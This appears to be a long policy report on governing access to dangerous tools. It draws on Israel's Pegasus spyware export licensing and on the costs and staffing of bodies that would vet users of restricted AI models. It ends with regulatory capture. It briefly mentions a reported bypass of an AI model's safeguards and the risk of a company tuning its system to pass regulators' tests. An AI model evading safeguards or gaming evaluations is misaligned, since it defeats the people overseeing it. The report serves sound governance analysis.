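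Making a pathogen from an open model's design still takes laboratory skill, equipment and usually an order from a DNA company. Controls at that stage apply whichever model the person used. But the select agent rules cover mainly named organisms and toxins, so a new pathogen that matched none of the 63 entries might not require registration.

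## Spyware: Israel's export licences for Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to government agencies. It can infect a smartphone without the owner clicking on anything, then copy messages, photos and passwords and turn on the microphone. Israel's Defense Ministry licenses the foreign sales and could have refused them. The ministry had little excuse for misunderstanding the product, which was developed by former Israeli intelligence operatives, according to Robinson of the Council on Foreign Relations. Yet several of the governments that bought Pegasus used it against journalists and political opponents. This was misuse by approved users, whereas the US pathogen rules guard mainly against thefts and accidents at approved laboratories.

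### How Israel licenses a sale

Israel's Ministry of Defense issues licences through its Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA) under a 2007 law. The law covers marketing as well as export, so a company may need one permit to pitch spyware to a foreign police force and another to deliver it. The ministry at one point let companies skip the marketing permit for some products and countries. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel eases rules on cyber weapons exports despite criticism from civil society* reports that the ministry said this would serve Israeli industry while maintaining international standards.

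Since December 2021, a state buying Israeli spyware has had to sign a new declaration before DECA, Israel's defence export control agency, will issue an export licence, according to WorldECR's *States must sign new Israeli spyware end-user declaration*. The state promises to use the system only against terrorism and serious crime, and could lose access to it if it breaks that promise. Janes reports that an appendix specifies that criticising the state is not "in and of itself" terrorism. This helps someone who has only criticised the state, but an official who wants to spy on that person can add another accusation.

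Some of the limits are built into the software. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), which draws on NSO documents from a US lawsuit, explains that each customer's licence caps the number of targets and simultaneous infections and lists the countries where the customer may attack phones. Before an attack, the system checks the country code of the target's number and the phone's current location. Most customers cannot attack phones in the United States or Israel. Adding a country requires NSO's approval and, Amnesty thinks, probably the export authority's.

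These checks can stop a customer from attacking a phone in the wrong country, but they can't distinguish a reporter from a terrorist. NSO appears to have a system called "Abuse Prevention", but according to Amnesty International, it manages rules that protect NSO and the customer from exposure, such as how often a customer may attack the same person.

### The evidence of misuse

In October 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO, accusing it of trying to infect about 1,400 devices through the app. WhatsApp had found more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among the targets, according to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). That is at least one target in 14, and the share could be higher if WhatsApp missed some.

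In 2021, the Pegasus Project, an investigation by more than 80 journalists, drew on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected for surveillance. Forbidden Stories, the Paris newsroom that led the project, said that at least ten government clients, including Bahrain, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, had selected journalists' numbers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the list contained the numbers of 189 journalists and more than 600 politicians and officials, including several heads of state and prime ministers.

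A number on the list doesn't prove that anyone hacked the phone, and in 2021 the reporters could point to only 37 targeted phones. The list looks more convincing now. Amnesty International, which gave the project technical support, says examiners have since confirmed infections on the phones of many people whose numbers are on it. The numbers also fall into groups that mostly match a single customer. Some groups include phones that seem to belong to the spyware operators, who test the system on their own devices, and a forger would have been unlikely to think of including those.

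Morocco denied using Pegasus, but in 2026 a former agent of its domestic intelligence agency contradicted this in Forbidden Stories' *Morocco Denied Using Pegasus. Documents and Insider Accounts Tell a Different Story*. The investigation also alleges that Morocco targeted French ministers, according to allAfrica's *Morocco* (2026).

The misuse has continued. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. Investigators found that at least 14 other people in Serbia were targeted with advanced spyware that year, many around the time of local elections in March. Some of these attacks used a variant of another program, NoviSpy, according to Starks (2026), in *Pegasus, NoviSpy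 variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*. A government that loses access to Pegasus may therefore already have a substitute.

NSO says that it doesn't know whom its clients target and that it ends contracts when it learns of abuse. In one product description, it tells customers that support staff can see security alerts but "cannot view any collected target or operational-related data". According to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, the court documents suggest that NSO, not its customers, operated Pegasus.

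According to Amnesty's more detailed account, the customer's operator enters a phone number and approves the attack. NSO supplies the method of infection, runs the servers that carry the stolen data back to the customer, and monitors the system for faults around the clock. So NSO may not know the victims' names, but only because it designed the system to keep them from its staff.

### Licences as diplomacy

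*The Battle for the World's Most Powerful Cyberweapon* (Bergman and Mazzetti, 2022), a year-long investigation for The New York Times Magazine, found that Israel had made Pegasus a key part of its national security strategy, according to GigaLaw's *Israel Using Pegasus Spyware as Part of Its National Security Strategy*. NSO's deals helped Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu seal the Abraham Accords, in which Arab states including Bahrain and Morocco agreed to establish relations with Israel. The sales also brought Israel influence in India and Panama, according to an essay from the University of Toronto's Munk School.

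Other reporting suggests that NSO and the Israeli state worked closely together. Forbidden Stories' *Codename “Morgan”* reports that NSO demonstrated Pegasus in Rabat in 2017 and worked with an Emirati intermediary on the Moroccan deal, and that the relationship reached the highest levels of the Israeli, Moroccan and Emirati governments. An NSO co-founder travelled to Panama on an Israeli diplomatic passport in 2013, according to Citizen Lab's *Co-Founder of Controversial Spyware Firm Had Israeli Diplomatic Passport* (2026).

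This suggests that the regime had a second purpose. The ban on most customers attacking American phones fits this explanation, since spying on Americans would anger Israel's most important ally in a way that spying on a Moroccan journalist would not. But the evidence doesn't prove that DECA traded a particular licence for a particular treaty. Most states consider their foreign relations when they approve arms sales, and Israel's Foreign Ministry openly helped write the buyers' declaration.

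The Defense Ministry has responded by describing its procedures. According to The Media Line's *After NSO Leak, Israel Should Update Its Arms Export Laws*, the ministry said it regulates marketing and export under the 2007 law, with control lists based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding international agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology. The lists determine which products need a licence, but the ministry's account does not cover why DECA approved particular buyers. An activist told the same outlet that the law mentions international treaties but not human rights accords specifically.

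Israelis who challenged NSO's export licence got little help from the courts. In 2016 the legislator Tamar Zandberg and the lawyer Itay Mack asked for the licence to be suspended. At the state's request, the court heard the case in private and put a gag order on the judgment. *Revealed* (2018), a press investigation, quotes Esther Hayut, the president of the Supreme Court, as saying that Israel's economy "rests not a little on that export". The investigation also found that even parliament's defence committee lacked basic details of most defence exports. In July 2020 a Tel Aviv court rejected a separate request to revoke the licence (Amnesty International, *Court rejects bid to revoke notorious spyware firm NSO Group’s export licence*, 2020).

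### Fewer eligible buyers and a US blacklist

Israel responded to the 2021 scandal by cutting the list of countries eligible to buy such tools. The list now seems to consist mostly of Western democracies and to exclude Morocco, according to Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *Israel masked its arms deals to repressive regimes for decades. Here’s how*. The article cites a Haaretz report that the ministry blocked a deal between Morocco and another Israeli spyware company, QuaDream, which then closed. A sale of Pegasus to Morocco also fell through. The ministry's refusal is the clearest sign that DECA changed its behaviour, because refusing a deal costs the seller money, while requiring a new form does not.

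It is less clear what happened to systems already in use. Israel has approved Pegasus sales to states including Serbia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Rwanda, according to Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now, whom Panagiotopoulos cites. If a Serbian agency hacked the rector, either Serbia remained eligible or nobody switched off its system. NSO could presumably have switched it off, since Pegasus depends on servers that NSO runs.

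The US Commerce Department added NSO to the Entity List, its export blacklist, in November 2021, and NSO lost money for years afterward. By October 2025, it had recovered to roughly breaking even or making a slight profit, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. It must have kept or found enough customers to recover. A Georgetown Law article also expresses doubt that the listing has prevented spyware sales.

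The blacklist led NSO to spend heavily on lobbying in Washington. Panagiotopoulos puts its US lobbying fees at $7.6 million or more from 2020 to 2024. In May 2025 US officials said that the Trump administration would not seek NSO's removal from the list, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported. The White House also had no plans to rescind President Biden's 2023 order, which effectively stops US agencies from buying Pegasus. According to Haaretz, Netanyahu's office, part of the government that licenses NSO, also lobbied Washington on the company's behalf in the months before March 2026, without success.

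### WhatsApp in court

NSO first argued that it was immune from WhatsApp's lawsuit because it acted as an agent of foreign governments. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2021, and the case continued after the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in 2023, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*. NSO also argued that the Pegasus code was a state secret that it could not legally produce in the United States, according to Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp. The court sanctioned NSO for failing to hand over all of the code, Courthouse News reports.

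A judge found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to SecurityWeek. Five months later Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million, as CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports. Dividing each total by the 1,400 devices shows how much this mattered:

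- The jury's award: about $120,000 per device
- After the reduction: about $3,200 per device

NSO had spent more on lobbying than the reduced damages, so the damages alone were unlikely to change how it worked. The injunction Hamilton issued at the same time looked far more serious, because it permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users and NSO had said that such an order could force it out of business. Pegasus relies on flaws in widely used software such as WhatsApp, according to The Record's *Judge bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp users with spyware*.

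NSO was still in business a year later. In June 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, accused it of breaking the injunction with messages that tried to trick users into clicking malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). A Meta investigator said that 23 new WhatsApp accounts had features Meta associated with NSO's testing. But WhatsApp would not explain in detail how it had found them, for fear of teaching spyware companies to avoid detection. In October Hamilton ruled that the evidence wasn't clear and convincing enough to hold NSO in contempt (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026).

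Apple dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information. A court could reduce this risk by having an independent expert examine such information in private, although WhatsApp might not trust even that. NSO has appealed against the liability ruling, the damages and the injunction, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

The lawsuit has probably done more to expose NSO than to restrain it. Amnesty used internal documents from the case to describe the country checks and NSO's part in each attack, neither of which DECA had made public.

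### New owners and an old licensor

In October 2025 American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars. The deal needed DECA's approval, and NSO said the Israeli Defense Ministry would continue to regulate the company, according to heise's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*. In November NSO named David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and friend of President Trump, as its chairman. Friedman wants NSO to sell to American law enforcement agencies.

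Panagiotopoulos points out that the Entity List covers only foreign companies, so an American corporate structure might free NSO from it. In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, another spyware maker, which suggests its position on spyware may be softening. But NSO was still on the Entity List in June 2026. NSO's new leaders promise stronger governance and more careful choice of clients. The Serbian case casts doubt on that promise, though the sale to whoever hacked the rector may have happened under the previous owners.

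### What staff and money could not have fixed

DECA, the defence ministry's export control agency, could have refused Saudi Arabia without a bigger budget. Refusing a buyer takes less work than vetting one, and WhatsApp had publicised the abuse of Pegasus two years before Israel tightened its rules. The ministry also had reasons to want the sales, including exports and better relations with the buyers. Even if more analysts had written warnings, their superiors would still have had to weigh them against an agreement with the country concerned.

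Extra inspectors would have seen little of how customers used Pegasus after a sale. Customers often keep the control screen and the stolen data in a server room at their own headquarters, where even their analysts can see only the cases they work on. The nuclear software centre RSICC, by contrast, keeps a copy of everything that users run on its secure server. NSO could build something similar into Pegasus, such as a sealed record of every phone number a customer attacks, which an independent reviewer could open after a complaint. This seems feasible because the system already checks each number against the list of permitted countries.

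Buyers would probably resist a mandatory record of their targets, because few intelligence agencies would let a foreign company or government hold one. France considered buying Pegasus, but President Emmanuel Macron rejected it in 2020 to avoid depending on foreign technology, allAfrica reports. One interviewee in OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says* said that NSO promises its clients confidentiality but that there is no way to verify this. A mandatory record would add to these worries, and NSO would lose sales, including some that Israel wanted for diplomatic reasons.

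Without a record of how a buyer uses Pegasus, Israel's Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA) has to rely on the buyer's account. Most of the known abuses were discovered through a leak, by WhatsApp's engineers, or by laboratories that examine victims' phones. Those methods miss people who never learn they were targets. DECA can threaten to ban a state that breaks its promise about how it will use Pegasus, but the best proof would usually be on that state's servers.

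## Staff, money and skills: what the cases imply for a new body

Israel's licensing agency could have refused Pegasus buyers without hiring anyone, but a body that has to pick out a few dangerous applicants among thousands of harmless ones needs staff. The other cases give a rough idea of how many. A blank cell in the table means that no figure is public.

| Governing body | Handled in a year | Staff | Annual cost | Cost per decision | Typical delay |
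|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSICC (nuclear codes) | 5,027 packages | | $4.7–5.9 million, before waivers | $940–$1,182 | |
| BIS licensing unit | 30,500 applications | 218 | $74 million | $2,400 | 62 days |
| US pathogen programme | 4,210 personal approvals | 62 inspectors | $26.5 million | $3,000 a year per cleared person | |
| White House partner list | | | | | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | | | | | 2 days (target) |
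| OpenAI, Daybreak | 2,000 organisations and workspaces in total | | | | |
| Israel's export agency | | | | | |

The figures span several years, and the pathogen programme's cost dates from 2016. The three bodies with known costs spend roughly $900 to $3,000 per applicant or user, a narrow range given that their work is as varied as distributing software, licensing shipments and securing pathogens such as anthrax. Each also spends this money on other work, so vetting alone probably costs less. The companies may have the most efficient process, but they publish neither staff numbers nor costs.

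### The public bodies that test AI models

A body that restricts AI tools also needs people who can judge what a tool can do. Most governments would have to borrow these people from the public bodies that already test AI models, or compete with those bodies to hire them.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
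| Staff | Probably about 30 | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140 |
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus a loan | £66 million (about $88 million) | |
| Can it compel developers? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its $10 million allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American figure, because it also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, and the estimate of 30 is based on that comparison.

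IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan, or $26 million for a basic version. The President requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The $84 million would cover testing models, writing standards, tracking foreign AI and advising the rest of government, but not checking who uses a model, so a new vetting body would need additional money.

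The figures for the British institute come from the AI Security Institute's *About* page. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). DSIT, its parent department, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. That is about ten a year since 2023, but it gives little idea of how many people it takes to process 20,000 applicants.

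The EU's AI Office has over 40 people in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two units that enforce the AI Act together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. When the EU advertised those posts, it had not yet agreed the budget they depend on. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* gives a figure of 53 extra staff, which may include the 40.

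### Pay and turnover

The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). IFP uses almost the same figure, $195,200, for a technical specialist at CAISI, because that is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. Many of the British institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay.

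None of the three bodies seems to publish a turnover rate, but their leaders have changed often. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The head of CAISI's parent agency has also run CAISI since then. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Those three would be a tenth of the staff if CAISI has about 30 people.

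In June 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had an interim director and listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist. By November its *Careers* page described Irving as the former chief scientist, and two new directors had signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), which at least keeps her expertise in the institute.

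The EU has had more trouble filling jobs than keeping people in them. It advertised for a lead scientific adviser on AI in late 2024 and still hadn't chosen one the following May, despite dozens of applications (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, 2025). It now has a chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. The 40 new enforcement posts may make turnover worse, because they come with one-year contracts that the office can extend to six years at most (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026).

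Turnover reduces the work a body gets from each post. Suppose a specialist stays two years and the body then takes six months to hire, clear and train a replacement. The post is productive for 24 months out of every 30, or 80% of the time. If specialists stay only one year, the figure falls to 67%.

### Workload and waiting time

The number of people a task requires is:

staff = decisions per year × hours per decision ÷ productive hours per person per year

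A full-time employee is paid for about 2,000 hours a year. If holidays, illness, training and meetings take up 500 of those, 1,500 remain. The hours needed per decision are harder to estimate, but existing regimes suggest a range. If all 218 people in the BIS licensing unit worked only on licences, each application would get about 11 hours. If an hour of staff time costs $133 (a $200,000 post divided by 1,500 hours), RSICC's ordinary fee would pay for about seven hours, and the $242 it adds for a closer review would pay for just under two. Three hours per applicant would therefore be fairly quick but not careless for a new body.

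At three hours each, 20,000 applications a year need 40 people. With exactly 40, though, the body would fall behind, because applications don't arrive evenly. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. The average time from application to decision is then:

W = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Both rates must use the same unit of time. A biologist who reviews the hardest applications might, for example, finish five a week on average.

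| Cases arriving per week | Share of time busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 0.4 weeks |
| 4 | 80% | 1 week |
| 4.5 | 90% | 2 weeks |
| 4.75 | 95% | 4 weeks |
| 4.9 | 98% | 10 weeks |

Going from 4 to 4.9 cases a week adds less than a quarter to the biologist's workload but makes applicants wait ten times as long. At 4 cases a week, the biologist has room for one extra case each week and can soon catch up after a busy spell. At 4.9, there is room for only one extra case every ten weeks, so one bad week causes delays for months. A manager who sees a specialist idle a fifth of the time may be tempted to cut the post or give it more work, but doing either will lead to complaints about delays.

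The formula is most useful for small groups of specialists. In a large team, anyone who is free can take the next case, so random variation matters much less. If 80 ordinary applications arrive each working day and the team can decide 81, the formula gives an average wait of one day, plus the time the review takes. The same model could explain the 62-day average at BIS only if the bureau's capacity exceeded its arrivals by one application every two months. Such a close match is implausible, so applications there probably spend most of their time waiting for other departments or a senior official.

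A surge in applications is a greater risk for a large team. For example, a new version of the tool could double demand to 160 applications a day for 20 working days.

- With 42 officers, who can decide 84 a day, the backlog reaches 1,520. Once demand returns to 80 a day, the team has room for only four extra cases a day and needs 380 working days to clear it, about a year and a half.
- With 50 officers, who can decide 100 a day, the backlog reaches 1,200 and takes 60 working days to clear.

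With eight more officers, about a fifth more staff, the team would recover from a surge in three months instead of a year and a half. A body that vets users of AI models should expect such surges, because developers release new models every few months. A team of 42 officers would face the next surge long before it had recovered from the last one.

### A budget for 20,000 applicants

Suppose a public body vets 20,000 applications a year, including renewals, for access to a hosted simulator of human populations. It approves 90% of them for one year each, so it has 18,000 users at a time. These figures are assumptions, as are the hours, alerts and staff levels in the table.

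| Task | Workload | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | 20,000 applications × 3 hours, plus a quarter more staff for surges | 50 | $10.0 million |
| Monitoring | 18,000 users × 2 alerts a year × half an hour | 12 | $4.2 million |
| Investigation | 1% of alerts (360 cases) × 40 hours | 10 | $3.5 million |
| Appeals | A quarter of the 2,000 refusals × 12 hours | 4 | $0.8 million |
| Security | One analyst on duty day and night (6 people), plus 4 engineers | 10 | $3.5 million |
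| Management and support | One person for every eight others | 11 | $2.2 million |
| Overheads, contracts and office computing | | | $7.2 million |
| Total | | 97 | $31.4 million |

The staff costs are based on IFP's estimates for CAISI. IFP puts a technical post at about $350,000 a year, a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. The table uses that figure for monitoring, investigation and security posts. For the other posts it uses $200,000, assuming a salary of about $110,000 and the same multiplier. The support ratio is in the middle of IFP's range of six to ten technical staff per support worker. As in IFP's estimates, the last line adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing.

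The total comes to about $1,570 per application, which is mildly reassuring because it falls between RSICC's fee and the BIS figure. But it rests on so many assumptions that it could easily be off by a factor of two, and it leaves out the cost of running the simulations. If each user ran one simulation a year with 275,000 model calls, as in the *SocioVerse2* example, the host would pay for about 5 billion calls. At an assumed tenth of a cent each, that would add about $5 million a year, and a heavy user might run hundreds of simulations. The body would probably have to charge users for simulations.

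The two assumptions that matter most are the hours spent on each application and the number of alerts each user sets off. The next table varies both and keeps the rest fixed.

| Hours per application | 1 alert per user a year | 2 alerts | 10 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 people, $16 million | 60 people, $22 million | 156 people, $63 million |
| 3 | 84 people, $26 million | 97 people, $31 million | 194 people, $73 million |
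| 8 | 178 people, $50 million | 190 people, $56 million | 287 people, $97 million |

Spending eight hours on each application instead of three would add about $24 million. Ten alerts per user per year instead of two would add about $42 million, even though that is less than one alert a month. So a body that wants to save money should probably improve its monitoring software before it shortens its interviews. It could also raise the threshold for an alert, but it would then miss more misuse.

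A body with a fixed budget is likely to adjust in less visible ways. If alerts rose to ten per user and the monitoring team stayed at 12 people, each alert would get six minutes instead of 30. The team would still close every alert, so its closure rate would not show that reviews had become shorter.

The budget also depends on specialists accepting government pay. Assuming an industry package is worth $2 million a year per person, matching it for the 32 people in monitoring, investigation and security would cost $64 million a year, twice the whole budget. If the law allowed it, the body could pay industry rates for two or three experts who are very hard to replace. IFP points to special hiring authorities that let CAISI's parent agency pay senior researchers more than the normal maximum.

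### From 1,000 users to 100 million

RSICC's $940 fee gives another way to estimate how the cost of individual vetting grows with the number of applicants. The last column assumes three hours per applicant and no spare capacity for surges.

| Users | Cost at $940 each | Vetting officers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.94 million | 2 |
| 100,000 | $94 million | 200 |
| 100 million | $94 billion | 200,000 |

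A regime with 1,000 users can easily vet each one, but it has few users to share the fixed costs. The ten security staff in the worked budget cost $3.5 million regardless of the number of users, which is $3,500 per user at this size. A small regime therefore makes more sense inside an organisation that already guards its computers, such as Oak Ridge, which houses RSICC.

Vetting 100,000 people individually would cost slightly more than the British institute's annual budget. A government could afford that for a tool it considered dangerous enough, but it would do better to vet employers. If the users belonged to 2,000 organisations of 50 people each, and the body spent 20 hours on each organisation, it would need 27 officers instead of 200. But it would have to trust each organisation to know its own staff, and people without an employer would need a separate way to apply.

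At $940 each, vetting a million users would cost $940 million, four times the entire 2026 BIS budget. Individual vetting by a public body probably becomes unrealistic somewhere between 100,000 and a million users. Charging users would protect the public budget, but a $940 fee alone would exclude most individuals, including nearly all the harmless ones.

Covering 100 million users would cost $94 billion, 400 times the BIS budget. An automated identity check at an assumed $1 each would cost $100 million. If 1% of the checks failed and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each failure, the body would need about 110 reviewers. This is affordable, but identity checks establish only who someone is. To control what people do with the tool, the provider has to check their requests, as Anthropic did with the classifier it added to Fable 5 after the June order.

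The government's job then changes from vetting users to supervising the far smaller number of companies that serve them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten US firms that build the most advanced systems. They argue that regulation should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses, partly because a legal threshold based on a model's properties soon goes out of date. Their subject is the risks of developing AI, but the small number of firms also makes it easier to supervise how companies vet customers. If the EU's 71 enforcement staff divided their time among ten firms, each firm would get about seven people.

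Seven people couldn't check a company's customers one by one, but they could open accounts under false identities, send prohibited requests and count how many got through. They could also draw a random sample of refusals and see how many were mistakes. They would need enough skill to catch a company that has tuned its system to pass their tests, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves warn of the government's "dearth of technical expertise". A draft bill in the US House would have CAISI license independent auditors to examine the developers' models, according to Transformer. That would require fewer government staff, but the auditors would depend on the industry for income.

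### Skills that AI testers don't have

The EU's recruitment notice is a useful list of what enforcing AI rules takes. It asks for:

- specialists in testing models, protecting their weights and getting past their safeguards;
- experts in particular dangers, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons;
- lawyers with experience of audits or investigations;
- operations staff who track what each company has promised and flag missed deadlines;
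- paralegals who keep case files in order.

A regime that vets users needs most of these people, plus some not listed in the notice. Someone has to recognise a forged passport, trace the owner of a shell company through a foreign registry and call an applicant's supposed employer. Banks and immigration services employ people who do this every day. Such staff cost less than AI researchers and are easier to find, so a new body should probably hire them first.

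The scarcest people are those who can connect an application for access to what the tool does. For a population simulator, a reviewer would have to judge whether a study of how crowds leave a stadium needs a model of the people inside it. A computer scientist might miss what makes the study suspicious, and a former police officer might not know what an ordinary study looks like. The EU notice seeks social scientists who have worked with deployed AI systems, but they would compete with everyone else for the same 40 posts. The wider EU administration is also short of staff with AI and IT security skills, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*.

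Nationality and clearance rules shrink the pool of candidates further. The EU's posts are open only to EU citizens. The British institute can hire almost any nationality for technical work, but jobs that involve secret material usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved to the UK could therefore test a model's safeguards, but usually couldn't read an intelligence file on someone suspected of bypassing them.

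### Legal powers and access to records

A well-funded body can still have no influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order took it offline, but that the results had little effect on the decision. No company or federal agency is legally required to act on CAISI's findings, so officials could also ignore the additional findings that an $84 million budget would produce.

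The British institute has no regulatory power either, so it depends on what developers choose to share. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models, but the institute says it has "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both could be true if some companies share more than others, which is the weakness of a voluntary arrangement. The institute got early access to Mythos Preview because Anthropic offered it.

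The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2026 its AI Office can require developers to hand over information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. It can also order them to fix problems, and the law allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for most breaches. These powers apply to the companies that provide AI. A body that vets users would also need power over applicants and the organisations around them. It would have to be able to:

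- refuse or withdraw access, and make a host carry out the decision quickly;
- demand records from employers, cloud companies and payment firms;
- penalise organisations that vouch for false applicants;
- pass evidence to prosecutors without breaking privacy law.

Only a legislature can grant most of these.

Records held by other agencies are just as important. Suppose an applicant works for a consultancy in Singapore. The export control bureau might know that the consultancy's owner once tried to buy restricted chips, the Treasury might be considering sanctions against the firm, and an intelligence agency might suspect it is a front. A vetting officer who can see only public lists would find nothing and approve the application. Better training wouldn't help, because the officer has no way of knowing the other files exist.

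Governments find this kind of sharing hard even among established agencies. IFP notes that the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. GAO found that the departments that review export licences have the same trouble getting access to information BIS holds.

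## How the power to exclude is misused or captured

A governing body with enough staff and strong legal powers can still deliberately exclude people who should have access. Stronger powers may make this more likely, because a permit that is hard to get is worth more, and the companies that hold one have more reason to influence who else gets one.

### Theories of capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler held that firms get favourable rules from politicians in exchange for votes, campaign money and jobs. A few firms that each stand to gain millions will organise to get a rule, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars won't organise to stop it. Control over who enters their market is one of the most valuable things firms can obtain. Stigler's example was the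 Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since it was created in 1938.

A restricted access regime controls entry by design, so Stigler's theory predicts that approved users will want strict entry rules. But almost any rule benefits some company, so capture is easy to allege.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They call regulation captured when it repeatedly serves the regulated industry instead of the public because the industry intended and worked for that result. An accuser must explain what the public interest required, show that policy shifted from it towards the industry's interest, and prove that the industry meant to cause the shift. A rule that merely happens to help a big company does not count as capture. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would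 be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the rules still do some good and are worth repairing.

AI policy researchers have mostly worried about rules that are too weak. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and 15 of them described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss. The interviews show what experts fear but don't measure how often companies have this influence. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition expressed the same fear and asked Congress to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

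*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes pressure in the other direction, from government on developers. Without a shared standard for access, each developer negotiates alone with the government, and a developer that officials have just labelled a security risk can hardly refuse them. Developers can also gain from cooperating, since giving the government early access may help them win contracts. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers only capture by industry, so it leaves out officials who use a regime for their own ends.

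### Five ways a regime goes wrong

Established companies can use access restrictions against their rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House framework, which smaller developers still can't read. The three companies could have used their comments to shape it in their favour, but there is no public evidence that they tried. Its exemption for open models may also help some of their competitors.

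Officials can use exclusion to reward friends or punish critics. RUSI recounts that the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company and the Defense Department disagreed over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The timing suggests punishment, since a dispute about how a customer may use a product doesn't make the product unsafe. The evidence that the June order was also a punishment is weaker because officials had a specific report of a bypass, although they had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities.

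Evidence of motive is strongest where foreign policy replaces the stated aim of the restrictions. Several investigations reported that Israel used Pegasus licences in its diplomacy, though none proves that it traded a particular licence for a particular treaty.

A regime can also expand to cover new groups. The June letter relied partly on a rule about the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but it barred every foreigner. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April 2026 together amount to a licensing regime, although the President's June order disclaimed any intent to create one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, adds that it is unclear whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.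 There is good evidence that the scope grew, but little that anyone set out to expand it. Scope can grow without a plan because stretching an existing power is easier than asking Congress for a new one.

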